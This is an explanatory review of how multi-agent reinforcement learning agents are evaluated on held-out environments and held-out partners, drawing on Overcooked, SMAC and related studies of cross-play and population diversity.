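# Testing multi-agent systems on new environments and new partners: how two-axis evaluations work and what they show

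## Agents, partners and environments: the background

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, or agents, that act in the same world, so what each achieves depends on what the others do. Researchers often build such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action (or the probabilities of several actions) for each situation. A policy that worked in training can fail later because the other agents behave in unfamiliar ways, the environment is unfamiliar, or both.

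In the cooking game Overcooked, a training method that prepared agents for new partners did not prepare them for new environments. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained simulated chefs with Fictitious Co-Play and paired them with 114 strangers recruited online. These teams delivered more soup than teams that paired people with any of three other kinds of agent. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, used the same method to train chefs, each in a single kitchen, then tested them in 100 kitchens with the pots, onions, plates and serving counters in different places. The chefs scored zero in every one, although the recipe and controls had not changed.

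A partner is another agent or a human who acts in the same episode as the agent being tested. The environment is everything else in the task: the map, objects, starting positions and rules. A layout, or level, is one particular arrangement of the environment, such as one kitchen. Partners and layouts are "held-out" when experimenters keep them out of training and use them only for testing. A test can therefore use held-out partners (the partner axis), held-out layouts (the environment axis), or both.

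### The game and the score

The standard mathematical description is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. The game is fully cooperative when all the agents have the same reward function.

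For two chefs, a state is a complete snapshot of the kitchen: where each chef stands, what each one holds, where the pots are and how many onions each pot contains. At every time step both chefs act at once, the rules turn the snapshot into the next one, and both chefs receive the same reward. Play stops after a fixed number of steps, and one such run is an episode. With π for the agent's policy, ρ for the partner's and m for the environment, the score that Jha and colleagues use is

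S(π, ρ, m) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ and bₜ are the two chefs' actions, R is the shared reward, and E stands for the average over everything random in the start and in the play. S is the total reward that this pair can expect from one episode in this environment.

In this formulation, m determines only the states in which an episode can begin. The position of a pot is part of the starting state, so a new kitchen changes the starting state but not the rules. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same convention. A "new environment" in most of the Overcooked research is therefore a fairly modest change, since the recipe stays the same.

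To test generalisation, an experimenter chooses which partners and environments to average S over. They can keep the layout m fixed and draw new partners, keep the partner fixed and draw new layouts, or draw new partners and new layouts together. A two-by-two test scores all four combinations of familiar and new partners and layouts.

S describes the pair as a whole, so a low value does not show which chef went wrong, and a high value does not establish that the two cooperated, since a strong player can make up for a weak one. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suggest that mixed human and AI teams may have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag because of the AI system's individual skill rather than cooperation.

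### Overcooked and its five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked* because they wanted a task that was difficult because of the coordination it required. The kitchen is a grid. At each step, a chef moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is directly ahead. To make a soup, the chefs carry three onions to a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, fetch a dish, fill it from the pot and take it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the chefs a shared reward of 20.

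A chef or a counter can hold only one item at a time, and chefs can use empty counters to pass items to each other. Chefs can also block each other. In the version that *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes, if both chefs try to enter the same cell at the same time, neither moves.

Details vary between research groups. In the experiments of Strouse and colleagues, the chefs cook tomatoes and earn an extra point for each one they put in a pot, because a reward that comes only at the end of a long chain of actions gives a learner little feedback. Their episodes last 540 steps between agents and 300 with people, compared with 400 steps in the experiments of Carroll and colleagues and 200 with people in those of Zhang and colleagues. Readers need to check these details before they can compare raw scores from different papers.

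Carroll and colleagues ran their experiments in five layouts, which later researchers adopted as the standard set. Most of the layouts isolate a particular coordination problem.

- **Cramped Room** is one small shared space. The chefs collide easily, and most of the difficulty lies in keeping out of each other's way.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** puts each chef in a separate room with access to the same pots. One room has its ingredients close to the pots and its serving counter far away, and the other room has the reverse. The pair does best when each chef takes the job that is short on that side.
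- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop. Both chefs can circulate clockwise or both can circulate anticlockwise, and the two arrangements work equally well. If they choose different directions they block each other.
- **Forced Coordination** has a dividing counter that neither chef can cross. Ingredients and dishes are on one side, pots and serving counter on the other, so one chef has to pass items across and the other has to cook and deliver.
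- **Counter Circuit** is a loop around a long central counter. A chef can carry everything around the loop alone, but passing ingredients over the counter is faster. The choice of direction from Coordination Ring arises here as well.

These differences affect what a score means. In Forced Coordination, both chefs must contribute to every delivery, but in Counter Circuit one competent chef can score some points with a useless partner. An average over all five layouts therefore mixes scores that require cooperation with scores that one chef may have earned alone.

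Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and say that almost all of them address only the range of partners.

### How two perfect agents can fail together

The simplest way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. Training raises the score S(π, π, m), but an agent can score very well on this measure and still be useless to any other partner.

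Suppose that two chefs in a ring-shaped kitchen have only one decision to make, clockwise or anticlockwise, and that they earn 1 if they choose the same direction and 0 if they do not. One self-play run happens to settle on clockwise. A second run, identical except for its random seed (the number that sets the initial network and the early exploration), settles on anticlockwise. Each agent earns the maximum with its own copy and nothing with the other agent:

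| | Partner: agent A | Partner: agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A (clockwise) | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B (anticlockwise) | 0 | 1 |

A convention is an arbitrary but workable way of coordinating, such as "always clockwise". Cross-play means testing an agent with partners from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation, which starts with a table like this one covering all the runs. The average of the diagonal is the self-play score, the average of the remaining cells is the cross-play score, and the gap is the first minus the second. A large gap indicates that the agents depend on conventions their partners do not share. If each run is equally likely to pick either direction, the expected self-play score is 1 and the expected cross-play score is one half. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot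 Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the same arithmetic for robots that have learned to swerve left or right when they meet head-on, where robots from different runs crash half the time.

Cross-play between seeds can also mislead. Jha and colleagues point out that all the runs may settle on the same convention, which produces a high cross-play score even though the agents have not learned to adapt to anyone. If six runs each settled on one of two equally likely conventions, all six would match about 3 per cent of the time. In actual training the conventions are not equally likely, and a quirk of the algorithm or the kitchen could push every run towards the same one.

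More self-play does not fix the problem. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trace it to symmetries, or options that are interchangeable in terms of reward. Agents that train together can agree on one of these options, but nothing makes separately trained pairs choose the same one. Once a pair has chosen, neither agent gains by switching alone, so training stops giving them experience of other conventions. Zhang and colleagues found such a split in Coordination Ring among separately trained agents in one pool. At the bottom left corner with an onion in hand, some preferred to go up and start a clockwise circuit, while others preferred to go right and start an anticlockwise one.

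Self-play has a much better record in two-player games of pure competition, such as chess and Go. An opponent's surprising move can only help a player who has prepared for the best reply, but a partner's surprising move can ruin a joint plan. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the AI player plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, it counts on the best joint outcome, worth 8, but both players get 1 when the human makes a mistake.

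### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

The problem of working with an unfamiliar partner has two names, which originally meant different things. Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination as a problem for designers. Several teams must agree in advance on a learning method, but they cannot share information about the agents it produces. Each team trains its own agent, and the agents must then cooperate as soon as they meet. Ad hoc teamwork, a term that Peter Stone and colleagues introduced in 2010, means joining teammates without prior joint training, regardless of who they are or how they came to behave as they do.

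A game with ten levers shows that the two problems can have opposite answers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. If both players know that the other was also designed to meet strangers, they should pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Treutlein and colleagues add the case of an agent whose teammates are ordinary self-play agents. That agent should pick one of the nine, because its teammates never pull the tenth and it would score nothing by pulling it.

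Later papers use the terms "ad hoc teamwork" and "zero-shot coordination" more loosely. Du and colleagues treat ad hoc teamwork as another name for cooperation with novel partners. Jha and colleagues use "zero-shot coordination" for partners produced by the same method with different random seeds, and "ad hoc teamwork" for people and for partners produced by a different method. Zhang and colleagues use "zero-shot coordination" for human partners too. Readers therefore need to know who the partners were to interpret a claim of success at zero-shot coordination.

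### Three ways of training

*Independent PPO in self-play.* Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) plays batches of episodes, makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. In independent PPO (IPPO), each player learns from its own observations and treats the other player as part of its surroundings. Du and colleagues describe the weakness of all such independent learning, which is that one player's problem changes whenever the other player improves. IPPO still reaches high self-play scores, which is one reason Wolski and colleagues give for building on it. Jha and colleagues add a recurrent network, a form of memory that lets an agent's choices depend on earlier events in the episode, including its partner's actions.

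*Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP) is a form of population-based training, which here means training one agent with a pool of varied partners. Strouse and colleagues first train 32 agents in self-play that differ only in random seed. They keep three snapshots from each run, for a total of 96 partners: the untrained network, the network at about half its final reward, and the finished one. The different seeds produce different conventions, and the snapshots add different levels of skill without extra training. In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from the pool. The partners are frozen, so the new agent can raise its score only by adjusting to them. When all the training takes place in one kitchen, as in the comparison by Jha and colleagues, the partners use that kitchen in many different ways but have no experience of any other.

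*Procedural generation.* Here a program writes the layouts. The generator of Jha and colleagues works as follows:

1. It picks one of the five standard kitchens at random and strips it to walls and floor.
2. It places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter along walls that the chefs can reach, then adds a second set on the wall space that remains.
3. It puts the two chefs on free floor cells. In the two divided kitchens it puts one chef in each half, so that somebody can reach every essential object.
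4. It turns about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and pads each one with extra wall to a 9 by 9 grid.
5. It compares the positions of the objects with those in the held-out kitchens, and starts again if they are all the same.

The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Its last step excludes only exact copies of test kitchens, so a training kitchen may still closely resemble a test kitchen. The agent trains by self-play, with itself as its only partner, and almost never sees the same kitchen twice. Jha and colleagues call this method Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC).

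### Two research traditions

The concern with unfamiliar environments came largely from work on single agents. Roboticists used domain randomisation, which randomises the details of a simulator so that a policy does not depend on any particular detail. In 2019 and 2020, Karl Cobbe and colleagues used generated game levels to measure overfitting, or how much of an agent's skill was tied to the levels it had trained on. Multi-agent researchers also adopted generated levels but, as Jha and colleagues observe, they typically tested their agents with the same teammates as in training.

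Research on unfamiliar partners grew out of ad hoc teamwork and the failures of self-play. It usually varied the partners while keeping the environment, such as a kitchen or a card game, fixed. It had more in common with research on unfamiliar environments than their separate benchmarks suggest. Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play as a remedy for arbitrary conventions. It trains each agent on its own randomly relabelled version of the game, so that no pair can rely on a private way of breaking ties between equivalent choices. Hu and colleagues compare this to domain randomisation, because a policy should work however the partner breaks ties, just as an object detector should give the same answer from any camera angle.

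## Holding out environments

Experimenters test whether an agent can cook in kitchens it hasn't trained in by changing the layout and keeping the partner familiar. The partner is usually a copy of the agent, so a drop in score comes from the new layout and not from an unfamiliar partner's behavior.

### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Define a space of layouts. This usually means writing a generator and setting limits for everything it varies, such as the width of a kitchen and the number of pots.
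2. Draw a training set of L layouts.
3. Draw a separate test set, and never train on it.
4. Train the agent until its reward stops rising.
5. Play the finished policy on both sets and compare the average scores.

The generalisation gap is the training score minus the test score. For an agent π that plays with copies of itself,

G = average of S(π, π, m) over training layouts − average of S(π, π, m) over test layouts

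A large gap means that much of the agent's skill is specific to the layouts it trained on. Experimenters usually repeat the procedure with larger values of L to see how many layouts it takes to close the gap. *Certifying cooperation* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for teams of agents, reports that it can take as many as 10,000 layouts in ProcGen, a suite of generated single-agent video games.

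A small gap is harder to interpret, because an agent that plays badly everywhere also has one. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) recommends measuring a "random floor", the score of a player that acts at random on the same levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight ProcGen games and tested them on 100 others. In the game heist, the agents averaged 2.88 on the held-out levels and the random player averaged 3.15. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, about twice the random player's score on those levels, but did not improve their held-out score.

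Test scores also depend on how the policy picks its actions. A tester can either draw actions according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels when actions were drawn and 0.60 when the most probable action was always taken, while a random player scored 1.17. Keshari examined the published code of twelve ProcGen projects and found that eleven test on held-out levels. All eleven draw actions from the policy, but nine of them don't set this explicitly in the code that runs the test. His experiments involve single agents and a small training budget, but neither problem is specific to single agents.

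### Where the test layouts come from

If the test layouts come from the same generator as the training layouts, they differ only in the ways that the generator varies. A gap near zero then shows that the agent can handle the generator's usual output. Layouts made by hand or by a second generator can contain arrangements that the agent has rarely or never met. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, for example, trains agents in generated kitchens and tests them in hand-designed ones. The gap in such a test can reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, because the hand-designed kitchens may be harder to score in. Researchers can separate the two with an oracle, an agent trained directly on the test layouts to indicate what score is achievable there.

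A generator can also vary the layout without varying the need to cooperate. *Certifying cooperation* makes this criticism of multi-agent generators in general. One of its examples is MEAL, which generates Overcooked kitchens at three levels of difficulty, none of which guarantees that the job requires more than one chef. In such kitchens, two copies of an agent could get a high held-out score just by staying out of each other's way.

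### Four games and up to 10,000 levels

A widely used survey of generalisation in reinforcement learning, by Robert Kirk and colleagues, explicitly leaves multi-agent problems out. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, were among the first to measure how much an agent gains from more varied levels and from more varied co-players. They used four games, each with its own level generator:

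- HarvestPatch has six players who collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster when more are left in the same patch, and a bare patch never recovers. Each player gains by taking the last apple, and the group loses the patch for the rest of the episode.
- Traffic Navigation has eight players who earn 1 point for reaching a goal and lose 1 for each collision. The maps range from 10 by 10 to 20 by 20 cells, with walls that create narrow passages.
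- Overcooked has its usual two chefs, in kitchens between 4 and 9 cells on each side, with one to three of each kind of station. Each chef sees only the 7 by 7 cells around it.
- Capture the Flag has two teams of two in a maze of rooms and corridors. The generator builds half of the map and joins it to a rotated copy, so neither side has an advantage.

The agents trained by self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. Each training set contained all the smaller ones. The test set was 100 further levels from the same generator. McKee and colleagues ran every condition ten times (nine in Capture the Flag). This table gives the average reward per player, first on the training levels and then on the held-out levels:

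| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 152.4 / 96.9 | 65.5 / 6.3 | 359.7 / 0.4 | 213.6 / 3.0 |
| 10 | 115.1 / 101.0 | 58.7 / 28.4 | 345.5 / 2.8 | 222.1 / 45.0 |
| 100 | 113.5 / 110.0 | 59.8 / 51.4 | 351.8 / 103.0 | 174.4 / 128.8 |
| 1,000 | 114.1 / 109.8 | 58.7 / 58.5 | 296.6 / 244.6 | 159.0 / 147.7 |
| 10,000 | 114.6 / 112.5 | 59.0 / 58.9 | 284.4 / 274.0 | 161.7 / 150.5 |

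The most extreme failure was in Overcooked. A chef earns 1 point just for putting a tomato in a pot, but chefs trained in a single kitchen averaged 0.4 points in a new one, so they hardly ever did even that. Training in ten kitchens barely helped.

McKee and colleagues tested the effect of the number of levels with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the scatter among runs of the same condition. The ratio of the two, F, was 4.8 in HarvestPatch, 314.9 in Traffic Navigation, 106.8 in Overcooked and 12.8 in Capture the Flag. After correction for testing four games, the p-value was 0.0025 in HarvestPatch and below 0.00001 in the other three, so chance is very unlikely to explain the effect in any of the games.

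At 1,000 levels, the gap is 0.2 in Traffic Navigation but still 52.0 in Overcooked, or about 18 per cent of the training score. The Overcooked gap falls to 10.4 at 10,000 levels. Their summary that the gap approaches zero at around 1,000 levels therefore fits Traffic Navigation well, but not Overcooked. In pairwise comparisons, they found no significant difference in the gap between one level and ten in Overcooked or Capture the Flag, although they describe the improvement from that first step as sizeable.

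The gap also narrows because training scores tend to fall as the training set grows. In Overcooked, the training score drops by 75 points between one kitchen and 10,000, while the score in new kitchens rises by 274. In HarvestPatch, the drop in the training score accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the narrowing. Part of that drop may be unrelated to learning, because with a training set of one, the training score depends on how many apples that level happens to contain, and the scores varied widely from run to run. Without a random-play baseline for HarvestPatch, it is also hard to tell how much skill a held-out score of 96.9 represents, since a player moving at random will collect some apples.

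### Better at home, worse elsewhere

Raw rewards are a poor measure of skill in Capture the Flag. When both teams are copies of one agent, they are equally strong, and the average reward partly reflects how many flags and tags a match happens to produce. McKee and colleagues therefore had the populations play each other, with 100 matches for each pairing, and computed Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the two sides have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first side's expected result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, is

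1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

They rated each population once on the single level that all of them had trained on, and once on the held-out levels:

| Training levels | Elo on the shared training level | Elo on held-out levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

Elo ratings are relative, so they are comparable only within a column. Ratings on the training level peak for the population trained on 100 levels and then decline, while ratings on new levels keep rising, although the last step adds only 20 points. On the training level, the agents from 100 levels are rated 121 points above those from 10,000, so by the Elo formula they should win about two in three matches against them. On new levels they are rated 121 points below and should lose about two in three.

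The population trained on only one level has the lowest rating even on that level. McKee and colleagues suggest that navigation is hard to learn on a single large map with rare rewards, while a varied set includes some easier maps to start on.

### Mixing agents with different training

In a second set of tests, McKee and colleagues combined agents from different populations and recorded the results in matrices. Each row gives the number of levels the scored agent trained on, and each column gives the number for the rest of the group. In Overcooked, one agent from each population formed a pair. In Traffic Navigation, one agent joined seven from the other population, and in HarvestPatch, one joined five. The researchers filled in each matrix twice, once on the shared training level and once on held-out levels.

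In new Overcooked kitchens, scores rise steadily from pairs in which both chefs trained on one level to pairs in which both trained on 10,000. An agent scores higher if it trained on more levels, and also if its partner did. The partner's effect does not necessarily involve cooperation, because the two chefs share a score and a partner that can cook in any kitchen raises it even if the other chef can't.

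The matrix for the shared training level is more informative about cooperation, because both chefs know that kitchen. Two agents that trained only there work together fairly well. The score generally falls when one of them is paired with an agent that trained on more levels. An unfamiliar layout cannot explain this drop, so the likely cause is a mismatch between partners. The highest scores come from agents that trained on 100 or 1,000 levels.

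In Traffic Navigation, all the combinations score about the same on the shared training level. On new levels, an agent earns more reward when its own training was more varied, and also when the group's training was.

In HarvestPatch, the highest individual scores go to agents trained on one level that join a group trained on 10,000 levels, and the lowest go to agents trained on 10,000 levels that join a group trained on one. This holds on both familiar and new levels. It may be because groups with varied training leave more apples to grow back, and a greedier newcomer eats them. McKee and colleagues do not test this explanation, but the result is still a reason not to treat an individual's score as a measure of cooperation in a game where interests conflict.

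### Larger populations

The experiments described so far vary the levels. To vary the co-players, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents together, and in Capture the Flag also 16. They drew each episode's players at random from the population. The agents had the same design and differed only in their randomly initialized networks and their experience, so the researchers first had to check that larger populations were more varied.

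Their measure is expected action variation. Roughly, it is the chance that two members of the population act differently in the same state. They calculate it by collecting a pool of states from play, presenting each state to every agent many times, and recording how often each agent picks each action. For agents i and j in state s, the distance between their choices is

d = ½ Σₐ | πᵢ(a | s) − πⱼ(a | s) |

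where πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that agent i picks action a. Expected action variation is the average of d over all pairs of agents and all the collected states. It is 0 if all the agents have the same policy and 1 if no two agents ever pick the same action. The rough description is exact only for agents that do not randomise. Two copies of an agent that flips a coin between left and right will act differently half the time, yet their distance is 0.

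Variation increased with population size in all four games. With eight agents it reached 0.54 in Overcooked, 0.49 in HarvestPatch, 0.44 in Capture the Flag and 0.18 in Traffic Navigation. To check the measure further, McKee and colleagues gave the members of some four-agent HarvestPatch populations different built-in preferences about how to share rewards. This raised the variation from 0.30 to 0.37, while giving all four the same preference left it at 0.30.

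Training in larger populations improved performance in Overcooked and Capture the Flag but made no significant difference in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. In Overcooked, the average score in mixed groups rose from 199.5 for agents that trained alone to 302.9 for agents from populations of eight. In Capture the Flag, the Elo rating rose from 751 for a population of one to 1145 for a population of sixteen. Most of the benefit in both games came from the first additional agents. Low variation in behavior between agents might explain the result in Traffic Navigation. In HarvestPatch, however, behavior varied almost as much as in Overcooked, so a population can evidently vary in ways that do not help its members play with others.

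McKee and colleagues trained each of these populations on one level and measured its performance on that same level. The agents that trained on many levels belonged to populations of one, except for the four-agent HarvestPatch groups, with and without built-in preferences, for which the paper reports only the variation in behaviour. The experiments therefore measured both kinds of training diversity but did not cross them, so we cannot tell from their results whether eight partners and 1,000 kitchens together are better than either alone, or whether one can substitute for the other.

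### StarCraft without looking

A widely used benchmark, SMAC, had a more basic version of the same problem. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced it as a set of small, hand-designed battles in the video game *StarCraft II*, in which each agent controls one unit. Each battle has a fixed number and type of units in fixed starting positions. Within a few years, agents were winning most of the battles nearly every time.

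Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, asked how much of this success depended on seeing the battlefield. If a battle always starts the same way and the rules involve no chance, a team can win by replaying a fixed list of moves. They trained agents that received only the current time step and their own identity. Overall, these agents did clearly worse than agents with normal sight, but they did equally well on some maps and failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14.

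SMACv2 remedied this by having a program randomly pick the unit types and starting positions for each episode. Ellis and colleagues also gave each type of unit its true range of sight and attack. The agents without sight then failed to learn a good policy on any map. The probabilities of the unit types are the same in training and testing, so the test layouts come from the same generator, but this mild novelty was enough to expose policies that replayed a sequence of moves.

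SMACv2 has remained harder than its predecessor. *MAGIC* (2026) reports win rates on both for two standard learning methods, QMIX and MAPPO. On 3s5z, one of the original maps where agents without sight had done as well as agents with it, QMIX wins 92.4 per cent of matches and MAPPO wins 94.1 per cent. In a SMACv2 battle between teams of five, QMIX wins 36.8 per cent and MAPPO wins 47.5 per cent, while the best of the six methods compared wins 66.5 per cent.

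Later researchers have examined whether the new maps require the intended reasoning. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) used SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the benchmark. They found that agents with memory beat agents without it by a large margin on SMACv2-style battles, but that actions depended only moderately on what the agents saw. In MABrax, where several agents control the parts of one robot's body, agents with no observations still earned substantial rewards on some tasks.

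The same group's *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, by Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), covers 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. Memory significantly improved the score in 16 of them. The researchers also checked whether one agent's private information helped predict a teammate's actions, a sign that the agents depend on what only some of them can see. It did in six of nine original-style StarCraft maps and two of three SMACv2-style maps, the same proportion. Three maps are too few for a firm conclusion, but there was no sign that random starting positions made the agents rely more on each other's knowledge.

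Randomisation also left the opponent's strategy unchanged. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that, in a test on three of the original maps, changing the difficulty setting did not affect the enemy's behaviour. The enemy units appeared to follow a single scripted order to advance and attack. SMACv2 kept a built-in opponent. A separate extension, SMAC-HARD, varies the enemy's strategy, and *SLICR* (2026) adds opposing teams trained by reinforcement learning to that extension.

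### What a copy of the agent hides

New layouts are good at exposing memorised positions and sequences of moves, because both stop working when the layout changes. They do not expose a convention that works in every layout. For example, an agent that always passes an oncoming player on the left never collides with its copy on any map. Its generalisation gap is zero, although it would collide every time with a partner who passes on the right.

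Tessera and colleagues produced this kind of failure in a game with no map. Four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and they share a reward for accurate predictions. Each agent normally sees only the last actions of its two neighbours. Agents that learned together scored 9.97 with memory and these observations. Agents that could observe nothing scored almost as well, 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without, because all four had settled on fixed patterns of action. The experimenters then replaced two of the four with players that followed their own patterns. Scores fell by about half, to between 4.04 and 4.80, even for agents that could see their neighbours' actions. In another test, new agents trained from the start with two such players, which began each episode at a random point in their patterns. The new agents that had memory learned to observe and predict these players.

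## Holding out partners

To test an agent with unfamiliar partners, experimenters keep the layout fixed and change the partner. They train the agent, freeze its policy, pair it with partners it did not train with, and average the scores.

A drop in this average can come from clashing conventions or from a partner that is bad at the task, but not from a new map. A good test therefore needs a way to tell clashing conventions from a lack of skill.

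### From another seed to a stranger

The most similar unfamiliar partner is an agent trained by the same method with a different random seed. Pairing agents from different seeds is the usual cross-play test for dependence on conventions, and it takes little extra work because researchers generally train several seeds anyway.

Earlier checkpoints, saved before a training run finished, test whether the agent can cope with a less skilled partner. They are a weaker test of whether it can cope with different conventions. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) found that the checkpoints in its experiments followed the same strategies as the finished agents and differed only in skill.

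Agents trained with other methods are a bigger change because they can have different habits, but they are not always unfamiliar. For example, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents, so another self-play agent is a fairly familiar partner for it. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object to tournaments between methods because some competitors may have trained with partners much like the ones in the test.

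A tester can also vary the partners deliberately, either by writing rules for them ("only fetch onions") or by training them with unusual rewards. Melting Pot uses such rewards for games in which players' interests conflict. These partners test whether the agent can fill whatever role is left open. The tester knows what each partner needs from the agent, so failures are easy to diagnose, but somebody has to write new rules or rewards for every game.

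A human proxy is a policy trained to imitate recorded human play. It tests how the agent copes with the timing and mistakes of real players, to the extent that the recordings capture them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, class the usual Overcooked proxy as a "middle-level" partner because its training data are limited in quantity and quality.

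Human partners are the least like the training partners. They differ from one another, and they adjust to the agent while it adjusts to them. Testing with people is also expensive, and researchers can't reproduce a person's behavior exactly in a later run.

### The test that set the pattern

The evaluation of FCP by Strouse and colleagues used several of these sources and became a model for later work. Before they recruited anyone, they tested their agents with three held-out groups:

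- a human proxy
- self-play agents with new seeds, which also varied in network design and amount of training
- untrained networks, which stood in for partners with very little skill

To build the proxy, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing five games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen. They trained the proxy on half of the data and a similar imitator on the other half. This imitator served as the training partner for a competing method. FCP agents did better with the proxy than the competing agents did, even though the latter had practised with the same kind of imitator.

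Strouse and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. This table gives the average number of soups that a pair delivered in an episode:

| Held-out partner | FCP | FCP without snapshots | FCP without snapshots, with varied networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

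Agents that had trained only with fully trained partners managed 6.9 deliveries with skilled partners they had never met, but only 1.0 with an untrained network. They had evidently learned to rely on a partner to do a share of the work. Testing them only with skilled partners would have understated this weakness.

The untrained networks were more familiar to some agents than to others. FCP agents practise with other untrained networks, so only the seed was new to them, as Strouse and colleagues acknowledge. A partner that moves at random is quite new to an ordinary self-play agent late in training.

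Strouse and colleagues used the held-out agents as a convenient substitute for people when deciding which agents were worth testing with human players. FCP performed best with both groups. Both tests used the five kitchens in which the agents had trained, so the results don't show how the agents would perform in a new kitchen.

### When every seed learns the same thing

A shared convention can raise cross-play scores without any adaptation. In Teiletche and colleagues' rendezvous game, two agents earn 2 points if they meet at one of four equally good landmarks. The researchers trained five batches of four self-play policies and recorded where each policy met its own copy. In one batch, each policy favoured a different landmark, while in another, all four favoured the western one. Cross-play would mostly fail within the first of these batches and mostly succeed within the second, although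 the training method was identical and the policies that all went west did not need to watch their partners.

Teiletche and colleagues describe this as a collapse of diversity because a batch covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. But chance is enough to explain that figure, since four policies that each pick a landmark at random would cover an average of 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴), or about 2.7.

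Their Overcooked results are unlikely to be due to chance. In all 20 self-play policies, fetching onions was the most frequent job or tied for most frequent, and serving soup rounded to 0 per cent of jobs. The chefs earn a reward for each subtask in this version, which may be why every run ended up behaving similarly. A tester who paired these seeds with each other would mostly be pairing agents that fetch onions with partners that do the same.

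The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also mislead, because agents that score poorly in both can have a small gap. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap for seven methods. One of them, maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), builds its pool of partners by rewarding them for behaving differently from each other. In Forced Coordination, MEP agents scored 38 with copies of themselves and 43 with agents from other seeds, a gap of 5. Agents trained with the paper's own method scored 193 and 160, a gap of 33. MEP had the smaller gap, but its agents scored only about a quarter as much with agents from other seeds.

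### Pairing every method with every other

A cross-method matrix is a stricter check. Each row corresponds to the method that trained the agent under test, and each column to the method that trained its partner. Diagonal cells pair agents trained by the same method with different seeds. If an agent's high diagonal score depends on a habit that its method always produces, its score should fall in the rest of the row, where its partners come from other methods.

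Kang and colleagues published such matrices in May 2026 for six methods, including self-play, FCP, MEP and their own, State-Blocked Coordination. Their method keeps the kitchen the same and creates varied partners by penalising them for coming close to a chosen state of the game. Each partner still has to do the job, so it finds another way, such as a different route around the kitchen. The main agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself, without being told which states its partners are avoiding.

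The tests covered all five standard kitchens and a game called Multi-Destination Spread, in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must occupy four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, so separately trained agents rarely agree on one. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents trained from other seeds. FCP agents scored 987 with copies and 236 with other seeds, and state-blocked agents scored 982 and 957.

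Most of the earlier methods scored substantially lower when their agents played with partners from other methods, both in this game and in Overcooked. State-blocked agents kept their scores high, and they often did better with another method's agents than those agents did with other seeds of their own method.

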